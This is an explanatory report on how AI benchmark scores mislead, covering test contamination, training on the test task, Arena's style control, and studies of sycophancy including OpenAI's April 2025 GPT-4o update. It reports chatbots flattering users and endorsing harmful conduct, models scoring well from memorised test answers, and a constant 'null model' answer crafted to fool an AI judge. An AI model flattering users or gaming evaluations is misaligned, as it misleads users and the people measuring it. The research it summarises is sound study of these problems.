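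Some models' accuracy was as much as 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's exact text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had memorised part of it. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems, which the researchers treated as a case of Goodhart's law.

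Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size. The developers of the leading models may have removed the test questions from the training data, or the models may have been good enough not to need remembered answers. The researchers leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

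### Giving every model the same practice

Practice on similar problems helps a model just as much on a fresh copy of a test as on the original, so the copy can reveal memorised answers but not this practice. To measure the practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice before the test, reasoning that a model that had already practised would gain less from it.

They took 56 models that had been through pretraining only and compared those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe putting test-like material into pretraining. Larger models trained on more data usually score higher, so the researchers fitted an equation that allows for this:

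A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computing used to train it and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Scores start to rise above r once log C passes the threshold c, and α sets how steeply they rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random error. The important number is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computing.

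"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared models trained before and after November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After all the models were fine-tuned on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU, or about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, the lead shrank to half a point on both tests, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Models trained with more compute still did better, so the fine-tuning hadn't simply brought them all to the same level.

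Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found a sign that the newer models had learned how to take a kind of test and hadn't just memorised answers. On two other benchmarks, where a model's answer is normally chosen using the probability it assigns to each possible ending, newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers turned the same questions into multiple-choice questions with four listed options, the newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU.

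More recent work has found the same pattern in models trained to reason about mathematics. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, had models practise on the benchmark's questions without the answer key, apart from a single example. Each model answered the questions several times and was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Specially trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math led the base model by an average of 27 points in the scores from the original papers, but the lead almost disappeared after the practice.

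Models that practised on the test's own questions may have simply adapted to those questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel had models practise on half of one benchmark and tested them on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same. A model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, was an exception to the main result. It kept its lead, so some post-training does add skill. These experiments mostly used small models and can't show how much of a leading company's latest gain comes from practice.

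### Whether the rankings survive

A buyer choosing between two models may not mind if both scores are inflated, as long as the better model is still ahead. The most reassuring evidence that the order holds comes from older programs that label images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt two image benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost a decade (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new version of ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on the new version of CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the top model dropped to third, while AlexNet, an early system, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

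The researchers separated the possible causes of the fall by writing the change in the error rate as a sum:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

S is the old test, S′ is the new one, and each L is a model's error rate. D and D′ are the much larger pools of images from which the two tests were drawn. The first bracket measures tuning to the old test's particular images, the second measures the difference in difficulty between the pools, and the last measures chance variation from drawing the new sample. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for only about one percentage point in either direction.

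The newest models' scores fell least. If tuning had caused the fall, they should have fallen most, since those models came after years of attempts on the same test. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the figure for CIFAR-10 was about 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest ones.

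Language models are a harder case because their training data may include test questions from anywhere on the web, whereas image researchers kept their test images out of the training set. Scores on GSM1k dropped unevenly across models, and an 8% drop for one model but not its rival is enough to reverse a close ranking.

Rankings of language models also differ from one benchmark to another. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs, ignoring ties. After every model had been trained for each test, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. This suggests that the models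 have a fairly stable order of ability, which unequal preparation partly hides. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest ones.

### Changes in scores and changes in behaviour

Models' behaviour can change even if their ranking stays the same. If every company trains its models to answer multiple-choice questions, for example, the models may all become more willing to choose an option when none is right.

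Contamination is an unlikely cause of that kind of shared habit. A model that has memorised a fix to Django, one of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, will write that fix when someone asks for it, but there is no obvious reason this would change how it answers a hospital's questions. The main harm is that buyers overestimate how well the model programs.

Practice on similar questions is more likely to affect ordinary use, because what the model learns applies to questions it hasn't seen. The newer models' skill at multiple-choice questions carried over to other benchmarks, and the Cohere model trained on Arena data wrote answers that GPT-4o preferred on prompts from the same site. If several companies train on the same kind of conversations, their models could learn to answer in the same ways. But the win rate doesn't show whether the Cohere model's answers were more accurate, or longer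 and better formatted.

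## Voters' preference for long and formatted answers

When two chatbots answer the same question, people tend to vote for the longer answer. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran a voting site modelled on Arena, where the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, runs another such site. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer there that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and most are a little shorter than an English word.)

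These figures don't show that people like length for its own sake. Better models may happen to write longer answers, and a longer answer may contain more of what the user needed.

### From votes to reward models

A reward model favours length more strongly when raters choose the longer answer more often. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers and choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry equation will learn to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, because at that gap the equation predicts a 60% chance that raters choose the longer answer.

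The chatbot then receives about 0.41 more reward whenever it writes the longer of two such answers. Because reinforcement learning favours whatever gets more reward on average, the chatbot may end up writing long answers nearly every time, even though the raters chose the shorter answer 40% of the time.

*From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1% of biased data was enough to give a reward model a significant bias towards formats such as lists, links, bold text or emojis. Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of a model's knowledge.

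### When a longer answer is a better one

If someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets, a 150-word answer that explains which tablets are a problem and when to call a doctor is better than "probably not". Another 150 words on the history of ibuprofen would make the answer look more thorough without making it more useful. A voter who can't check the facts may still prefer the 300-word answer because it covers more.

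In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji tested this by having crowd workers, experts and AI judges compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than ones that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy and other qualities separately significantly improved the AI judges' evaluations, particularly on facts, but not the crowd workers'. Perhaps the crowd workers hadn't noticed many of the errors, so a separate question about accuracy didn't help.

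Scale AI found that its voters favoured answers that took longer to load, and suggested that people associate a wait with careful thought. This is some evidence that voters reward the appearance of effort, since a delay doesn't change the text of an answer, but slower models might also be better in ways that Scale AI didn't measure.

Presentation can also have value. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and headings help a reader find one item in a long answer. *The RLHF Book*, a textbook on training models with human feedback, defends style more broadly, arguing that if this training only makes models more fun, "that is delivered value". So a correction that simply penalised long answers would sometimes be wrong.

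### AlpacaEval and the constant answer

Researchers first tried to correct for length in tests that used AI judges. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and the tested model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Developers could raise this score by making their models wordier.

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version. They fitted an equation that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, then used it to calculate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the term that AlpacaEval uses for length:

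tanh((length_A − length_B) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off for large values, so once one answer is far longer than the other, making it even longer hardly changes the correction.

Length control didn't prevent cheating on AlpacaEval. Later in 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a "null model", which gives the same answer to every question, could win most of its comparisons on the benchmark. They had written the answer to confuse the AI judge, so correcting for its length didn't stop it from working. The result has little bearing on Arena's human voters, who would notice an answer that ignored their question.

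### How style control works

Arena introduced its own correction, style control, in August 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, describe it as an adaptation of Dubois and colleagues' method to the Bradley-Terry model. The calculation starts by measuring four things in each answer: its length in tokens, and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each of these features, the difference between answers A and B is

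(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

where f is the length or the count. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, though the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The differences are then rescaled so that 1 means one standard deviation across all battles.

The rescaled differences, z_1 to z_4, go into the Bradley-Terry equation next to the strengths of the two models:

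P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ_1z_1 + γ_2z_2 + γ_3z_3 + γ_4z_4))

Each β is a model's strength, and each γ is the weight voters seem to give to one feature of style. Arena fits the strengths and weights to the votes together. It then multiplies the strengths by about 174 to put them on its usual points scale, and leaves the style terms out of the scores.

The calculation can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the same model writes answers of different lengths. It attributes part of model A's success against model B to length if A does better when its answer is longer, and none of it if A wins equally often whatever the length.

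LMSYS found that length mattered far more than formatting. Its weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 1.28 times the odds of winning (e^0.249). That equals a lead of about 43 rating points, which would raise a model from 50% to 56% of the votes against an equal opponent. The same difference in lists equals a lead of only about 5 points.

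The weights for formatting are this small only when the equation also includes length. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers usually contain more lists. In April 2025 LMArena fitted the weights again with emojis and tone included. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a weight of 0.238 for length, almost the same as before, and a weight very close to zero for emojis.

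### One comparison before and after

Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of their battles, and A usually writes 600 tokens where B writes 400. Without style control, A leads by 35 points. The relative difference in length is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.3, A's answers are two-thirds of a standard deviation longer, which is worth about 29 of the 35 points. After the adjustment, A leads by only 6 points and should win about 51% of battles with equally long answers.

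Huang, Wang and colleagues saw a similar change with real votes. They compared NVIDIA's own post-trained version of a model with versions that AI agents had post-trained from the same starting point. Without style control, NVIDIA's version scored 1,182 and the best of the others scored 1,161, which implies that NVIDIA's would win about 53% of battles between the two. With style control, their scores were nearly equal, at 1,095 and 1,094.

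The researchers had only 795 votes for this calculation, so the true weight for length could be anywhere from slightly below zero to well above Arena's.

After more training, the agents' models went through a second round of voting, and the same two models again had similar scores with style control, at 1,061 and 1,054. But in 65 extra battles between them, people chose NVIDIA's version 39 times and the other one 18 times. NVIDIA's version may have won mainly on presentation, or its fuller answers may have been more useful to the people asking, and the adjusted scores are the same in either case.

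### Which models moved

The table shows some of the changes in Arena's overall ranking when LMSYS introduced style control. Models can share a rank because Arena treats them as tied if their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
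| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small, cheap models, had shared a rank with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell well behind it once the ranking was adjusted for style. This matched a common complaint at the time that GPT-4o-mini ranked too high and the Claude models too low. The top model stayed first, so style alone didn't explain its position.

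On Scale AI's site, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth after a similar adjustment, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Google's models wrote the longest answers on the site. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone. Scale AI had used the models' raw output, and o3 didn't always format its answers, so it had probably been losing votes because of a technical detail in how the site ran it.

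Zilinskas and colleagues found larger changes in ranking on Compar:IA, a French government voting site, using about 127,000 votes on 116 models. When they adjusted for readability, vocabulary and sentence structure as well as length and formatting, 36 models moved by at least ten ranks. Two models from the French company Mistral, which both format their answers heavily, fell by 33 and 35 places.

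Style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without it. In August 2025, Arena made the unadjusted scores the default for models that search the web, because it had noticed that style affected votes differently for those models.

### What the adjustment can get wrong

LMSYS warned from the start that its analysis was observational, since nobody had padded an answer and shown both versions to randomly chosen voters. The weight for length therefore includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany length. For example, LMSYS noted that a model that works through the steps of a reasoning question will write a longer answer and may also be more likely to get it right. Style control would treat part of that model's advantage as style and remove it. LMSYS planned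 randomised trials to address this, but LMArena still described its work as observational in April 2025.

The adjustment also gives length the same weight for every kind of question. It treats doubling an answer from 20 to 40 tokens the same as doubling one from 2,000 to 4,000, even though the first change is much more likely to help the reader.

Another problem is that the effects of unmeasured features stay in the model's score. On Compar:IA, a one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of an answer's vocabulary went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length. Vocabulary isn't among the four features Arena adjusts for. Compar:IA's percentages aren't directly comparable with Arena's weights, because the researchers scaled the differences in another way. Arena's standard adjustment also leaves out tone, and when LMArena added it, the chatty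 experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking.

If style control removed only superficial appeal, the adjusted rankings should agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones were better measures of capability. They sensibly recommended publishing both rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on presentation. If a model falls 30 places after the adjustment, its original rank clearly depended on something associated with its style, though readers can't tell from the votes whether it is valuable.

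### Whether companies' answers have grown longer

If votes lead companies to favour longer answers, their models should have become wordier while unadjusted scores decided the ranking. The growth might then have slowed after May 2025, when extra length stopped raising scores in Arena's default view. Manning's textbook does refer to "the growing length of responses" from models trained with human feedback. Testing the idea would require putting the same questions to successive models from several companies, released before and after the change, and measuring the length and amount of formatting of their answers. None of the studies described here did this, so they can't show that answers grew longer across the industry or that style control made any difference.

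The second stage of Huang, Wang and colleagues' experiment provides one small demonstration that votes can lead to longer answers. Each AI agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to train it. The median answer from the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent's model grew from 61 tokens to 508. The model's score after style control went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 points behind, so its expected share of the votes against NVIDIA's version rose from 23% to 45% for answers of similar style.

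An answer of 61 tokens is two or three sentences, so many users were probably glad of the extra length. This model was an extreme case, and no company trained it. But the experiment also showed that models can please voters more without doing better on benchmarks. Eight of the ten agents narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's version in the adjusted scores, while benchmark results barely changed. The models that gained most with voters weren't the ones that gained most on benchmarks.

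Style control changes how Arena calculates its scores, but voters still favour longer answers, and a reward model trained on their votes will learn that preference unless its developers correct for it too. Voters' preferences don't seem to be changing. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found that the style weights were fairly stable over time.

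Like Arena's voters, those on Scale AI's site, on Compar:IA and in Huang, Wang and colleagues' experiment leaned towards longer or more heavily formatted answers. Wordiness across the industry therefore wouldn't by itself show that Arena caused it.

Companies have also not all ended up with the same style. Gemini's answers were the longest on Scale AI's site in September 2025, four months after style control became Arena's default. In the Compar:IA data released in July 2026, adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th, which could only happen if the models still formatted their answers very differently.

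## Voters' preference for agreement and flattery

Voters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Someone who tells two chatbots that antibiotics will cure their cold may vote for the one that agrees, either because agreement is pleasant or because they believe the claim. Style control doesn't adjust for agreement. Agreement is harder to adjust for than length because the user is often right, and then the answer that agrees with them is better.

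### Warmth, agreement and approval

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, give the example of a user who insists that the earth is flat and says their peers have just humiliated them for believing it. If a chatbot replies that this sounds painful, it is being warm but not sycophantic, because it takes no position on the shape of the earth. If it adds that the user is right, it has agreed with a false belief, which is sycophancy even if the wording is cold. A good reply would be kind about the humiliation and clear that the earth is round.

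Approval of a user's conduct is harder to judge. Suppose a user admits to keeping someone waiting out of spite, and a chatbot tells them they had every right to. The chatbot has made no factual error, but its reply is still sycophantic because the user behaved badly and needed to be told so. The same approval would be fair if a cancelled train had made the user late.

A chatbot can even flatter people by contradicting them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you".

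Researchers can check a factual claim against a reference book, but they have no such reference for conduct, so they usually compare a chatbot's judgments with people's. Some measures also count sympathy as sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues warn that developers who train chatbots to score low on such a measure may make them accurate but dismissive.

### The early test of human preferences

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five chatbots and found all of them sycophantic: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. They gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. They often backed down when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested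 a wrong answer, even while saying they weren't sure, Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27%, while GPT-4 was the hardest to sway.

All three companies had used human feedback in training, so the researchers looked there for a cause. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human preferences that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

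P(A preferred to B) = σ(α_1φ_1 + α_2φ_2 + … + α_23φ_23)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight people seem to give that feature, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although they also favoured truthful answers. The effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which is roughly the advantage LMSYS found for an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival.

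Sharma and colleagues also compared sycophantic answers with correct ones. They collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply persuasive, they had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. This was probably not only because the sycophantic reply agreed with the user, since it also argued its case in full while the bare correction gave no details. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

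Crowd workers, five per pair of replies, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, and unlike Arena voters, they were judging replies to someone else's belief rather than their own.

Training on these preferences had mixed effects. Two of the kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues tracked increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two kinds decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so they suspected that earlier training had contributed.

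### What Arena's voters choose

Arena's April 2025 analysis of sentiment used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones.

Neutral replies lost to replies in every other tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun. Adjusting the ranking for tone lowered xAI's Grok-3 as well as the experimental Maverick, and raised Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7.

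These results suggest that voters like expressive answers, although better models may just happen to be more cheerful. They don't show that voters like sycophancy, because Arena told Gemini to ignore what the user had written. Gemini would therefore have assigned the same tone to a cheerful reply that corrected a user's mistake and one that endorsed it.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested agreement using Arena battles in which the user had made a claim. An AI grader judged whether the claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time in one check and about 93% in another.

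In 12,759 Arena votes, the more agreeable answer won 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one won 19.8% of the time. In the other 51.8%, the two answers agreed with the user equally. Among only the votes where one answer agreed with the user more than the other, the more agreeable answer won 59%.

The table shows the gap between those two shares, in percentage points, for Arena and two datasets of choices made by paid or recruited raters. The two datasets are the Anthropic one that Sharma and colleagues used and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

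| User's claim | Arena | Anthropic | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that their results weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter, because people's overall preference for agreement is small and is partly a preference for agreeing with true claims. This fits the first two rows, but the last row is more worrying for Arena. Its voters leaned most towards agreement when the user's claim about morals or relationships was invalid, which is where agreement does the most harm. Anthropic's raters hardly leaned that way.

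One possible reason is that Arena's voters ask their own questions, while Anthropic's raters were playing the part of a user. Someone in a real quarrel with their sister has more reason to enjoy being told that she is at fault. The gap on Arena also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did.

The 23.4 figure may be based on little more than 100 comparisons, so the true gap could be ten points smaller. Such claims may also be too rare on Arena to affect a model's score much. The two answers in a battle usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won for another reason, such as being clearer or longer.

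### Sycophancy before preference training

A model can become sycophantic before it learns from people's choices between answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows how sycophantic the models were on questions about personal and social problems after pretraining, after training on example replies, and after training on preferences.

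| Model | Pretraining | Example replies | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the increase came from the example replies. Yang and colleagues also ran two other benchmarks, one testing whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure and the other whether it echoes the user's opinions. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

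OLMo 3's final training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, had a bigger effect. It raised the rate at which the model echoed users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%. Human votes are unlikely to explain that rise.

These results are the best reason to doubt that votes are the main cause of sycophancy, but votes could still matter. The benchmark in the table counts emotional validation as sycophancy, so part of the jump may just be a model learning ordinary politeness. Developers sometimes use existing chatbots to write the example replies, so a new model could inherit habits that the older chatbot picked up from votes. Large companies may also give preferences far more weight than the developers of these three models did.

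AI judges may also encourage models to agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that were likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy. They had the judge turn these values into grading instructions, then trained a small Llama model on the resulting grades. Instructions that emphasised the values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. A company trying to make its model kind could therefore make it slightly more sycophantic.

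### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user ratings making a chatbot more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and incorporated more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

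Adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can push a model towards flattery if the signal has enough weight. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest answer comes out ahead by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. If it has half the weight, the flattering answer comes out half a point ahead, so training favours it. OpenAI didn't publish its real weights.

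Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the trial users had liked the model, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

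OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday night after the release. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

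Every rating in this episode came from OpenAI's own users, and neither account mentions Arena or any other public ranking. The episode supports the critics' claim that a company can make a chatbot sycophantic by training it on what people like in the moment. But it weakens their case against leaderboards, because OpenAI didn't need one to do this, and any company with a thumbs-up button faces similar pressure.

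### Differences between companies

Sycophancy is common to all the big companies' models. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, using a version of GPT-4o from before the April update, according to their preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When given another set of prompts describing harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the actions 47% of the time.

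In response to general requests for advice, people approved of the user's past or planned actions 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues reported that the models' approval rate was 48% higher on average. This seems to mean 48 percentage points, because The Decoder, a technology news site, describes their chart as ranging from 38 points above the human rate (a small Mistral model) to 55 points above it (one of Meta's Llama models). If so, the models approved 77% to 94% of the time, and even the lowest rate was about twice the human rate.

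The difference may be smaller in everyday use. Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, typically 885 out of 3,027. The human replies they used came from newspaper-style advice columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than most people's advice to a friend.

Newer tests have found wider differences between models. Pulipaka and colleagues had an AI play a user who keeps pressing a chatbot over five messages. An AI judge then graded each conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4 (a failure that was central to the reply or repeated across the conversation). In 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got the worst grade 81 times and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times, compared with 12 times each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Failures to resist pressure ranged from 54 for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 178 for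 GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models' exact order may depend on the test's design. Gemini 3.8 Flash drafted the scenarios, and the researchers built two versions of each and favoured the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. This should have put DeepSeek's model at a disadvantage, so its low number of severe failures is more impressive. The two OpenAI models also differ by a factor of four, so a buyer can infer little about how sycophantic a model is from the company that made it.

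Sycophancy has not risen steadily at Google either. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored 8,830 responses from three generations of Gemini on a scale from 1 to 5, using prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, but the 2.5 generation was much more sycophantic. Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as first on Arena, which fits the critics' account, but one generation is too little evidence to link the ranking to the sycophancy.

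The models therefore show the same kind of fault, but at quite different rates, and a buyer who tested for it could tell them apart.

### Whether users want flattery

If people enjoy flattery, companies can profit from it without any public ranking. Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond to flattery in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. Some got a version that approved of what they had done, and the rest got one that disapproved.

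The participants who received the chatbot's approval became about 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the three experiments, people also rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

Another of the experiments also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, humanlike style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although the approval did change their judgment. This is a good reason to distinguish approval from friendly wording when measuring sycophancy.

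Cheng and colleagues argued that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the behaviour that harms users also brings them back. The experiments don't quite establish that. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People preferred approval to condemnation, but they might have liked tactful criticism better than either. The experiments also had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Participants also predicted their own behaviour after a single reply or conversation, while a company's income depends on whether users are still using the product months later.

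The GPT-4o episode suggests that users can like a model at first without staying satisfied. Trial users liked the update, but it drew a public backlash after its release, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. An Arena vote records only the immediate reaction, since a visitor can vote for bad advice about a quarrel and discover a week later how bad it was. A company can also see whether its customers come back. A leaderboard could therefore reward flattery more than competition for customers does, although thumbs-up buttons also record only immediate reactions.

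Product competition may also make chatbots more sycophantic through features built for other purposes. Many chatbots now use information about the user to tailor their replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A company might add such a feature so that customers don't have to repeat themselves, and make its chatbot more sycophantic as a side effect.

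A company could test whether Arena itself makes models more sycophantic by measuring sycophancy in every variant it tries there privately and checking whether voters ranked the most sycophantic ones highest. It would then need to check whether its own user trials would have led it to choose the same variant.

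## Why grading on accuracy alone rewards guessing

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. None answered "I don't know", and all three answers were wrong. ChatGPT's was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Answers like these are called hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. An answer that declines to commit is called an abstention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the PGGB question to introduce its explanation of why models guess when they could abstain. The researchers released a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published the revised article in April 2026. Three of the four work for OpenAI or used to, and the fourth, Santosh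 Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

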